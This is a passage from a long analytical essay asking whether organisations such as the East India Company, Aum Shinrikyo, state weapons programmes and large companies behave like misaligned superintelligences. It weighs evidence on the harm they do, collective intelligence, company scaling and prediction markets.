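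The rains failed in Bengal in 1769. By September, officers of the East India Company were receiving alarming reports of distress in the countryside, but they ignored them, according to the encyclopedia article *Great Bengal famine of 1770*. By the middle of 1770 many people were dying of hunger, and the Company went on collecting taxes. In 1772 Warren Hastings, its governor in Bengal, told the directors that net tax collections had been higher in 1771 than in 1768, although he believed that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. The collectors had made the survivors pay the taxes of those who had died. Adam Smith suggested in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that restrictions the Company's employees placed on the rice trade had also helped turn a shortage into a famine.

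Nobody knows how many people died. Bengal had no census until a century later, and History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* calls the famine "poorly documented". The Environment & Society Portal, a site on environmental history, puts the toll at up to ten million, a third of the population, and Borah's *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70* also gives about ten million. The ship that brought the news to England carried an estimate of two million. William Dalrymple's history of the Company, *The Anarchy* (2019), follows later research by Rajat Datta and gives about 1.2 million.

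Historians also disagree about how much of the blame belongs to British rule. Nationalist historians, writing about India's famines in general, have argued that ideology made the rulers indifferent to Indian suffering. Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023) considers it plausible that attitudes mattered, because the economist Thomas Malthus taught future Company administrators that famine was nature's response to overpopulation. His teaching cannot explain the response to the 1770 famine, because he was only four years old at the time. A simpler explanation is that the directors judged Bengal by its revenue, which held up, so by that measure there was no emergency.

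Good rains in 1770 ended the famine, but limiting the Company took longer. The first chance came in 1772, when the Company ran short of cash and asked the British government for a loan. Parliament took partial control of the Company in return. Borah argues that the famine brought on the wider financial crisis of that year. The Company continued to govern in India until 1858, when the Crown took over. Removing the Company did not end the danger, since more than two million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943–4 under a government whose priority was the Second World War.

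### Aum Shinrikyo

Unlike the cigarette makers and the East India Company, for which deaths were a by-product, Aum Shinrikyo set out to kill people. It began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo run by a man who later called himself Shoko Asahara. As Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara first taught that he and his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. He seems to have taken the last step after the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the movement spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes.

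Much of what outsiders know about the weapons comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led the project. The team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the movement, some of them on death row. Bleek worked on the early stages of the project and draws on the report for his account.

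By 1995 Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and around two dozen properties. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and its members included a doctor and a trained virologist. Its biological attacks, which began in 1990, appear to have harmed nobody, even though several members accidentally exposed themselves to the material. But its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

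Bleek thinks Aum failed as much because it bungled the work as because the work was hard, and he warns that a later group might be less inept. Asahara instead concluded from the failure that American warnings about biological terrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons facilities, apparently often without knowing what the facilities were for. An organisation can therefore get a lot of help with a terrible goal from people who would refuse if they understood it. Members who did understand had trouble leaving. In 1989 the movement had killed a member who tried to leave, and each crime gave the participants another reason to fear the police.

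The arrests after the 1995 attack on the underground ended the programme, but the police could have ended it sooner. In 1990 they arrested three Aum leaders for a fraudulent land purchase without discovering that the group was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. In 1993 they took samples after neighbours complained about a foul-smelling substance falling from one of Aum's buildings, but did not have them tested until after the attack.

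Successor groups still exist but have not carried out attacks of this kind, so the goal of mass death seems to have been mainly Asahara's own. The commenter who said that only leaders have goals was close to right in this case, although Asahara would have had neither the money nor the scientists without the organisation.

### State weapons programmes

The United States killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people when it dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since, but the American and Soviet governments kept building them until the world had about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Nine states now have roughly 12,000 between them.

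These states were not obviously misaligned. Their stated goal was to prevent an attack, which most of their citizens also wanted, and their leaders understood what the weapons could do. But deterrence only works if a government is prepared to carry out its threat, and doing so would be a disaster for almost everyone, including people in countries that had no say. Each government could believe it was acting sensibly while together they created a danger that none of them wanted.

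Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) modelled what would happen if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight and ruined harvests. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. The results depend heavily on how much soot reaches the upper atmosphere, which other researchers dispute. Even the worst of these outcomes would leave a few billion people alive, so it would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild.

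Fear of retaliation has limited the danger from nuclear weapons, and treaties have helped to reduce the stockpiles. Individual judgement has mattered too. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm and told his superiors so.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clearer case of misalignment. In the early 1970s the government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to conceal much of the work. The Soviet Union had just signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons, so its leaders knew they were violating it. They seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating as well, although President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, and many knew only their own part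 of the work.

Biopreparat's known harm is small compared with the harm its weapons were meant to cause. There is no confirmed case of the Soviet Union using them in war. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which belonged to the wider programme but not to Biopreparat, killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Two senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, left for the West in 1989 and 1992 and described the programme to Western governments. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Outside inspectors have never entered the main military laboratories, so it is uncertain how fully the Russian government complied.

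Aum killed more people with unconventional weapons than Biopreparat is known to have killed, but Biopreparat was far more dangerous. It had thousands of trained scientists, and its own state protected it from investigation for about two decades. Past deaths are a poor measure of how dangerous an organisation is when it mainly builds a capacity it has not yet used.

### An estimate for whole industries

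In *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health*, part of a series in the medical journal *The Lancet*, Gilmore, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) attribute 19 million deaths a year to tobacco, alcohol, ultra-processed food and fossil fuels. That is 34 per cent of all deaths in the world. They add a little over a million deaths from harmful commercial practices and consider the total a serious underestimate, because it leaves out many other products, such as lead and prescribed opioids.

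The figures come from the Global Burden of Disease study, a large international project that estimates how many deaths each risk causes. In outline, its researchers compare the deaths that happened with those they would expect if everybody's exposure to the risk were as low as possible. For a risk that people either have or do not have, the basic formula is:

share of deaths due to the risk = p(R − 1) ÷ (1 + p(R − 1))

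Here p is the proportion of people exposed, and R is how many times as likely they are to die of the disease as unexposed people. Suppose a quarter of adults smoke and smokers are 20 times as likely to die of lung cancer as non-smokers. Then p(R − 1) is 4.75, and smoking accounts for 4.75 ÷ 5.75, or about 83 per cent, of lung cancer deaths.

This method attributes deaths to products, and its formula doesn't include companies, so the result is the same whether a company lied about its product or sold it with an honest warning to people who wanted it anyway. For fossil fuels, it counts deaths from air pollution but leaves out the heating, transport and hospital electricity that the fuels provided.

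Gilmore and colleagues also give a higher total of 33 million deaths a year, or 58 per cent of all deaths. They reach it by adding 11 million for unhealthy diets, 10 million for air pollution from fossil fuels, 9 million for tobacco and 3 million for alcohol. This total is much weaker than the lower one. A smoker with a bad diet who lives beside a busy road and dies of a heart attack may appear in three of the four figures. The figure for diets also includes harm from eating too little fruit and wholegrain food, which is hard to blame entirely on companies that sell other food.

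The 9 million for tobacco is well above WHO's current figure of just over 7 million, which comes from a later edition of the same study. Smoking has not become that much less deadly in a few years, so most of the difference probably comes from a change of method. We can reasonably conclude that a few industries sell products that contribute to well over ten million deaths a year, but quoting 19 million as the number of people misaligned companies kill would be a mistake.

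### What would have happened without the organisation

Counting the deaths an organisation caused means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. This is difficult when several causes combine, as they did in Bengal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drought alone would have killed two million people, that heavy taxes in a normal year would have killed nobody, and that the two together killed seven million. Lower taxes would have saved five million people, and normal rain would have saved all seven million. The deaths due to each cause add up to twelve million, although only seven million people died, because preventing either cause would have saved many of the same people. Blaming the drought is therefore no defence of the Company.

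The answer also depends on what the organisation is compared with. The Company probably caused a great many deaths compared with a version of itself that lowered taxes in a bad year. The number might be much smaller compared with a different ruler who also lived off the land tax, but nobody can test this.

It is difficult to measure the harm done by a single tobacco company because its competitors can replace it. In a country where smoking kills 100,000 people a year, five companies might each supply a fifth of all smokers. If one closed, and nine tenths of its customers switched brands while the rest quit, annual deaths would eventually fall by only 2,000. The same is true of each of the other four, so the harm attributed to the companies individually adds up to 10,000 deaths a year. If all five closed and nobody replaced them, the reduction would eventually be 100,000. Each company can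 therefore truthfully say that its own closure would achieve little, even though the industry kills 100,000 people a year.

It therefore makes sense to treat the industry as the agent when its members act together, as the American companies did. They agreed not to compete on safety, jointly funded research bodies and kept to the same story. The Court of Appeals accepted that a loose group of companies and people can form a single "enterprise" under the racketeering law. One member, Liggett, eventually left the scheme by admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and by helping the government's case against the others.

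Even so, the deception did less harm than cigarettes themselves. People smoked before 1953, and many have continued despite a warning on every packet. The fall in American smoking after 1964 suggests that honest information a decade earlier would have saved many lives, but other things changed too, including taxes and the rules on where people could smoke. Kessler did not have to estimate how many deaths the deception caused, because a deceptive scheme is illegal under the fraud laws whether or not it succeeds.

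### The good that organisations do with the same powers

The powers that make organisations dangerous also make them useful. Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century, and WHO and its member states eradicated it by 1980. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign in 1958 and supplied over a billion doses of vaccine. It also created Biopreparat, and both projects relied on the state's ability to direct thousands of scientists towards one goal for many years.

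Companies have also done good on a similar scale. Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, used a mathematical model to estimate that covid vaccines prevented almost 20 million deaths in their first year. Gilmore and colleagues attribute about as many deaths a year to the four products. Drug companies made most of the vaccines for profit. Gilmore and colleagues acknowledge that commercial organisations can be good for health and that some of their products are essential to it.

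These benefits do not cancel out the harm, because people can usually have them without it. Nobody had to accept cigarette advertising to get vaccines, for example. But the benefits do rule out the simple argument that organisations are so dangerous that the world would be better off without them. Large organisations are needed to build nuclear arsenals, but also to feed eight billion people.

### How close organisations have come to an existential catastrophe

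Misaligned organisations are a real danger. Tobacco alone killed about 100 million people in the 20th century, and wars and political famines would add many more deaths. A commenter on LessWrong put the toll of unfriendly organisations in the tens of millions, which is, if anything, too low.

Hardly any of this harm threatened humanity as a whole. An organisation that needs living customers or taxpayers, such as a cigarette company or a tax collector, has a reason to stop well short of killing everyone. Aum had no such reason, but it wasn't competent enough to do it. Only a few organisations, all of them states, have acquired weapons that might cause an existential catastrophe, and so far none has caused one.

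The lack of a catastrophic nuclear war so far does not show that the risk is very low. Two rival states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, since 1949. If the chance of such a war had been 5 per cent every year, the world would have had only about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long, so the risk was probably lower. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 46 per cent, so the record does not show whether the annual risk was 1 per cent or much smaller. It may be even weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because the worst kind of war would have left nobody to look back.

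## How far an organisation out-thinks its members

The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, designed and built the first atomic bombs. No individual could have done that. But Muehlhauser's definition of superhuman intelligence requires being better than people at thinking in general, and an organisation can do something no individual could without meeting that standard.

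Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to his book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. Adding more of them, or organising them better, improves it.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot manage in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

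Organisations come closest to Bostrom's collective superintelligence, although he reserves the term for hypothetical systems far more capable than any existing group. They do badly on the other two forms, speed and quality. According to AISafety.info, no number of programmers could write an operating system in one minute, which is hard to dispute. Its other example is that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, though nobody can test this.

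These differences concern what a system can do directly. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually produce the other two, and an organisation that built a superhuman AI would be an example.

### Work that people can divide

Someone who worked at ten times the normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner. According to *Superintelligence 5*, ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner. How much a group gains depends on how much of the job its members can do at the same time. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made this argument about machines with several processors in 1967, and the arithmetic also works for people:

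S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here S is how many times faster the job goes, p is the share of the work that people can do in parallel, and n is the number of people. If the whole job takes one person a year, the part that can't be split up takes 1 − p of a year however many people work on it, and the rest takes p/n of a year.

| Share of the work that is divisible | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
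|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |

When a job is 90 per cent divisible, going from 100 people to 1,000 speeds it up by only 8 per cent.

The formula also leaves out the time people spend keeping each other informed. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk, which is 45 pairs for 10 people, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000. Suppose that keeping up with each colleague takes 0.5 per cent of a person's time. In a group of 100, everyone spends about half their time on this, so the group does the work of about 50 people who never need to talk. A group of 150 does the work of only about 38. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s, concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

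Organisations avoid most of this burden through hierarchies and standard procedures. If each of 1,000 people deals only with a manager and a few subordinates, 999 links are enough to connect them all. But information then passes through several people, any of whom may shorten it or get it slightly wrong.

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on a reference site about AI and mathematics, suggests that the best airliner Boeing can design is far superior to the best that any single Boeing engineer could design. Dividing the work makes it faster, since one team can work on the wings while another works on the electronics, as long as they agree in advance how the parts will fit together. The company can also draw on more specialist knowledge than any one engineer has.

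### Problems that one mind has to solve

Arbital contrasts this with a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010, when the best programs were still weaker than professional players. The company could field its strongest player, but it would lose to the world champion because its other employees could add little. Giving each of them a corner of the board would not help, since a good move depends on the whole board. If the company hired the champion, it would play about as well as the champion does.

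In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played one game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join in. More than 50,000 people took part. They had a day to choose each move, with advice from four strong young players, and they played whichever move got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves, but the game was hard, and the crowd played far better than its typical member could have. Discussion and voting can therefore make a group perform well above the level of its average member. The game is weaker evidence about companies, which can choose their staff and don't have to decide by vote.

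A group can also have many people attempt the same problem and keep the best answer. The benefit of adding each person shrinks quickly as the group grows. Suppose the quality of people's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 10 independent ideas will score about 65 on average, the best of 100 about 75, and the best of 1,000 about 82. Real groups gain less, because colleagues with similar training tend to have similar ideas.

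Someone in the group also has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that expert commentators at first took for a mistake. It turned out to be excellent. If an employee of the imaginary company had suggested such a move, the company's experts would probably have rejected it.

By 2016, Google's DeepMind had built a program, AlphaGo, that could beat one of the best human Go players. DeepMind's staff divided up the work of building the program, and the program chose the moves. On sbenthall's definition, which counts technology as part of an organisation, DeepMind played superhuman Go. But this doesn't show that people can play superhuman Go by combining their own judgement.

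Groups have more of an advantage in numerical estimates, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If people's errors are independent, the average of 100 guesses is typically ten times as accurate as one guess. Shared errors don't cancel, so if the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.25, even the average of a million guesses will typically be half as far off as a single guess. Arbital notes that few companies pool their employees' forecasts systematically, for example through internal prediction markets.

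### Whether groups have a general ability

People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others, and psychologists call the ability behind this pattern general intelligence, or g. If groups have something similar, it makes sense to call one organisation more intelligent than another. Otherwise, we can only say which tasks each organisation is good or bad at.

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for such an ability, which they called c, in two studies with 699 people (*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, 2010). In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, with an average correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers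 then used factor analysis to find the single quantity that could explain the most variation in scores. It accounted for 43 per cent of the variation, and the next best candidate for 18 per cent. In tests of individuals, g usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent.

A group's c also predicted how well the group then played draughts against a computer (a correlation of 0.52), while its members' average intelligence did not reliably do so (0.18). The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results, although c was a weaker predictor of success at an architectural design task (0.28). Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the cleverest member (0.19). It was higher in groups whose members took speaking turns evenly and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. If these results hold up, hiring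 intelligent people is not enough to make an organisation intelligent.

The figure of 43 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because weak correlations between tasks can produce a figure that high. When k tasks all have the same correlation r with each other, the first factor accounts for (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the differences. For the five tasks in the first study, that share would be 20 per cent if the tasks were unrelated and 42 per cent if the correlation were 0.28. At that correlation, a group's score on one task accounts for only about 8 per cent of the differences on another. The factor was also uneven, accounting for 74 per cent of the differences on the visual puzzles and 14 per cent on brainstorming.

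*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed six earlier samples, totalling 487 groups, and found that the collective intelligence factor explained little of the variation on many tasks. Credé and Howardson also suspected that some groups were not trying, which would make unrelated tasks look related because those groups would do badly at all of them. Woolley and two co-authors defended the measurement in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* (2018).

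The largest study in favour is *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. The factor again accounted for 44 per cent of the differences, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. However, all 22 studies came from Woolley and her collaborators and used their own tests. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, call this a major limitation because most of the published studies that the 2021 paper left out reached different conclusions. In one of them, members' average intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

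A separate analysis, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), pooled studies from several teams. Performance on a later task had a correlation of 0.26 with c, across 857 groups, but only 0.06 with the members' average intelligence, across 366 groups. However, larger reviews of group performance had put the correlation for average intelligence at 0.28, slightly above the figure for c. About 80 per cent of the pooled studies were also too small to detect such effects reliably. More worryingly, every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to find c succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least partly.

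The case for a single ability has weakened since then. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 29 groups of students and found that two factors fitted the scores better than one. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed a dataset the same size as the 2021 one and now favour a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning. A hierarchy can still have a general ability at the top, but a single score then leaves out a good deal about a group's abilities.

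Even if c is real, it only ranks groups against each other, much as an IQ test ranks people. It does not measure how far a group out-thinks its members, and the top-ranked group might still do worse than its best member would alone. The groups studied also had at most six members, so applying the results to an organisation of thousands involves a lot of guesswork.

### What happens as companies grow

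Company accounts provide evidence about much larger groups. The physicists Geoffrey West and Luis Bettencourt used data on more than 23,000 listed companies and found that profit per employee shrinks as the number of employees grows, according to a New York Times article quoted in LIRNEasia's *Economies of scale overridden by diseconomies of coordination* (2010). ScaleUpNation, a consultancy, reports from West's work that a company with ten times as many employees has 9.5 times the sales but only 6.2 times the net income, which means 5 per cent lower sales per employee and 38 per cent lower profit per employee.

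West blames bureaucracy, arguing in *Why Cities Keep Growing, Corporations and People Always Die* (2011) that young companies tolerate eccentric people and ideas, that this tolerance starts to fade at 50 to 100 employees, and that administration eventually dominates. The consultancy's figures fit this explanation poorly. Overheads, which include administration, grow only 8.8-fold when the workforce grows tenfold, so they fall per employee. Profits suffer because the direct cost of what the company sells grows tenfold, slightly faster than sales. Bureaucracy might still hold back sales by discouraging new ideas, but the accounts cannot show that.

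West later published a related result with other colleagues. Zhang, Kempes and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies*, examined 31,553 American and 3,160 Chinese companies and fitted the relation

net income = c × (assets)^β

where c is a constant. They found that β was about 0.85 in the United States and 0.83 in China, so a company with ten times the assets makes about seven times the profit. This supports the general pattern, but it does not confirm the original claim, because a company's assets and its headcount can grow at different rates. They also concentrated on companies that were making a profit.

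Profit per employee is a poor measure of how well a company thinks. It can be lower in large companies because they pay better, or because industries that need many workers, such as retail, produce large companies. A company with ten times the staff still makes about six times the profit, so it has far more money to spend on its goals. Total profit therefore matters more than profit per employee when we judge how dangerous an organisation is.

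As an organisation grows, its range of skills widens more slowly. According to MIT Sloan, researchers found that companies create new kinds of job more slowly as they get bigger, and mostly hire people for jobs that already exist. This fits Muehlhauser's view that organisations are less versatile than their size suggests.

### When a group does worse than its members

Groups often fail to use what their members know. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups of students to choose between three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, more than four fifths of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that each member saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter did. The members of each group still had all the facts between them, but they mostly discussed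 the ones they had in common. Large organisations routinely divide information among their members, and a secret one like Biopreparat does so on purpose.

Strategy may be another weakness. An Arbital article argues that strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their smartest employee and often seem worse than their chief executive. The article gives no data, and a strategy can look foolish to an outsider who doesn't know the drawbacks of the alternatives. Still, an overall plan is hard to divide among many people, and the person with the best plan often lacks the authority to carry it out.

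Organisations are also slow to deal with anything new. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. An employee can step in immediately, but no faster than anybody else could. The company made its contribution months or years earlier, when it decided on procedures and assigned someone to the shop. A digital mind might not have this weakness. Bostrom estimates that its components could be ten million times faster than neurons, although its speed of thought would also depend on how many steps each thought took.

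A misaligned organisation is therefore most likely to surpass any individual in large projects that its managers can break into parts and check. Developing weapons is such a project, so Biopreparat's size gave it an advantage over Aum. At outwitting an opponent, an organisation will usually be about as good as its best strategist if its leaders listen to that person, and worse if they do not. Its opponents can find strategists who are just as good, which they could not do against an AI that was better at strategy than any human.

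## How organisations redesign the way they think, and how well it works

Organisations constantly reorganise, retrain and re-equip themselves, so they can modify their own intelligence to some extent. The commenter under sbenthall's post claimed only that most of them cannot do it very well. Researchers have tested this in a few cases by measuring how organisations perform after changing the way they think.

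### What an organisation can and cannot change

An organisation can change its structure and rules, its members and their training, and its tools.

President Kennedy changed the rules for his advisers after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961. During the missile crisis eighteen months later, according to the psychologist Irving Janis in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Kennedy told them all, whatever their department, to question everything. He split them into groups that criticised each other's plans, and sometimes stayed away so that they would speak freely. Many of the same people took part in both decisions, so Janis gave the new procedure much of the credit for the better outcome. But two decisions are not much evidence, and Kennedy was also lucky.

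Hiring can make a big difference too. An employer that hires the top-scoring tenth of applicants on a test that correlates 0.5 with performance gets staff who perform about 0.9 standard deviations better than the average applicant. But using the same test again will not add another 0.9, and rival employers cannot all hire the same people. The gains from training run out more slowly. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament with thousands of volunteers. A probability lesson of about an hour made their forecasts roughly a tenth more accurate.

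Tools can take over part of the thinking. A shop manager who used to reorder stock by intuition can leave the ordering to a program that has every branch's sales figures.

None of this changes how a member's brain works. Most people can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once, and no employer can raise that to forty. Arbital makes the same point in computing terms, saying that a company cannot improve most of the basic algorithms it runs on. An AI might be able to improve its own, although it would need to know which edits would help as well as be able to make them.

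Replacing people is also slow. If 15 per cent of the staff leave each year, more than half of the original staff remain after four years. Those who leave take what they have learned with them.

### Correcting an action and correcting an assumption

In *Organizational Learning* (1978), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguish two ways an organisation can respond to an error. In single-loop learning, its members change what they do but keep the assumptions behind it. In double-loop learning, they change the assumptions as well. Argyris often compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever the room falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. A thermostat that could also work out whether 68 was a sensible setting would be capable of double-loop learning.

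Suppose a manufacturer keeps missing its delivery dates. It can pay for overtime, which is single-loop learning. If its managers instead discover that the sales staff promise impossible dates because their bonuses depend only on signed orders, and change the bonuses, that is double-loop learning. Only double-loop learning comes close to self-modification, because it changes how the company makes decisions and can also change what the company is trying to achieve.

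Argyris thought that organisations were good at single-loop learning and bad at double-loop learning. In a 1977 article he described a large company that dropped a product after losing more than $100 million on it. At least five people, including three plant managers, had known six years earlier that the product was a failure. Managers at each level softened the bad news before passing it on, so it reached the top late. Fixing the product's faults would not have addressed the reason for the delay, which was that people avoided embarrassing their superiors and avoided talking about doing so.

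Most of Argyris's evidence came from case studies and his own work as a consultant. Companies that call in a consultant probably have more trouble than most, so his cases are better evidence of how double-loop learning fails than of how often it does.

### An experiment in Indian textile factories

The best evidence on how much redesign can achieve comes from an experiment near Mumbai that began in 2008. Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), randomly assigned 11 of 17 textile firms to get free help from an international consulting company and used the other 6 as a comparison. The firms were large by Indian standards, with about 270 employees each, but their managers collected little information about the factory floor, and many of their yarn storerooms had no system. Checking and mending defects took up 19 per cent of the factory workforce, according to *Increasing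 Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials.

The consultants spent about 15 days at every plant, including those of the comparison firms. They set up measurements of output, quality and stock, and gave each plant a list of recommendations. They then spent four more months with the 11 treatment firms, helping managers adopt 38 practices that were standard in American, European and Japanese factories. These included recording every defect by type and reviewing the records daily, keeping the factory floor tidy, and tying pay to performance. Much of the programme therefore changed what managers noticed, what the firm recorded and who discussed it.

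Output in the treatment plants rose by 9.4 per cent, and productivity, which is output relative to labour, materials and capital, rose by 16.6 per cent within a year. J-PAL reports that defects fell by about half, while Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that collects business trials, puts the fall at about a third. The researchers estimated the extra profit at around $325,000 a year per plant. The consultants charged a discounted $75,000 per plant, but even at three times that price the work would have paid for itself within a year. Owners also began to leave more decisions about hiring, investment and pay to their plant managers, largely because the owners now had better information.

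Seventeen firms is a small sample, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The gain is also modest compared with the productivity gap between India and the United States. Indian productivity was then about 40 per cent of the American level, and a 16.6 per cent improvement would raise a firm at the Indian average to about 47 per cent.

Bloom and colleagues thought the firms had not already made these profitable changes mainly because they lacked information. Many managers had never heard of some practices, such as daily factory meetings or set levels of stock. They knew about others, such as measuring defects, but did not expect them to raise profits, and many thought their quality was already as good as that of other local firms. Competition did not force the worst-run firms to close, because the better-run ones had too little managerial time to expand and take their business.

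But the comparison firms had received the consultants' recommendations too, and they typically didn't adopt the more complex ones, so being told about a better method was not enough. They may have doubted the advice, or not known how to carry it out without someone in the factory to show them.

*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) reports that nine years after the experiment, the original treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread between firms. The reasons people gave most often for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors had too little time.

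So redesign worked, and much of it lasted. However, the firms had a lot of outside help in adopting methods that other companies had developed decades earlier. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they got better at discovering new methods themselves.

### Prediction markets inside companies

The Indian managers lacked facts that nobody had collected, whereas employees in the company Argyris described had the facts but did not pass them upwards. An internal prediction market is meant to bring out what employees know. They trade a security that pays, say, one token if a project finishes on time and nothing if it does not. If it trades at 0.3, that price implies roughly a 30 per cent chance of finishing on time. Someone who knows that the project is in trouble can profit by selling, without having to tell the boss.

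*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examines such markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous producer of basic materials. The details below come from an earlier version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which identifies the third company as Koch Industries. Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes.

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
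| Period | 2005–07 | 2010 | 2008–13 |
| Employees who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Rival forecast | ranges an expert chose | official forecast of weekly car sales | ranges or thresholds an expert chose |
| Market's mean squared error compared with the rival's | 27% lower | 26% lower | 8–9% lower |

A mean squared error 26 per cent lower means a typical error only about 14 per cent smaller, because squaring exaggerates large errors. If Ford's forecaster was typically off by 1,000 vehicles, the market was off by about 860.

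The comparison at Ford is the most interesting because Ford plans production around its official forecasts. At Google and Koch, the expert forecast was just a by-product of setting up the market, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz accept that the experts may have put less effort into it. The Ford result is also the least certain, because it covers only six vehicle models over 13 weeks, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two methods were equally good. The best forecast at Ford combined the two, with about two thirds of the weight on the market, so the expert still knew something the traders did not.

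Traders in Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. They overpriced success on those questions by about 24 percentage points, other things being equal. People working on a project and their friends tended to bet on its success, while experienced engineers elsewhere in the company bet against them. This bias had largely disappeared by the end of the sample, partly because bad traders stopped trading.

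More accurate forecasts help only if somebody acts on them. At one company-wide meeting, a Google executive admitted that the firm had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior manager, and that traders in the market had predicted this. The executive joked about "the lack of brown-nosing at this company", and Google changed its plans and filled the post that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz wanted to test whether markets generally had this effect by randomly choosing which goals would get a market, but Google had too few suitable goals. So nobody knows whether the better forecasts led to better decisions.

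They also know of four other companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known disaster. Executives have an obvious reason to dislike an early public measure of a failing project, but they can also have respectable reasons for closing or restricting a market. They may already have known about the problems, and a forecast of failure can count as inside information that a listed company has to disclose.

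In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (2024), Dan Schwarz describes the company's internal prediction markets, the second of which he built years after the first. About a fifth of employees had used the first market within three years. Its founders wanted to offer it to the public, but American gambling and financial laws stood in the way. By the time it closed in 2011, they had moved on. Cowgill, one of the founders, later regretted that they had not treated the internal version as a product in its own right.

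Schwarz started the second market in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed a bet by late 2022. He had trouble getting managers to use it. A vice-president at Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, told him that an earlier prototype would help the divisions share safety figures, but then said that this was against his own division's policy of restricting them. The managers who forecast Google's demand for data centres mostly accepted that a market would be more accurate. But they also needed forecasts they could explain and adjust, and they gained little personally from accuracy.

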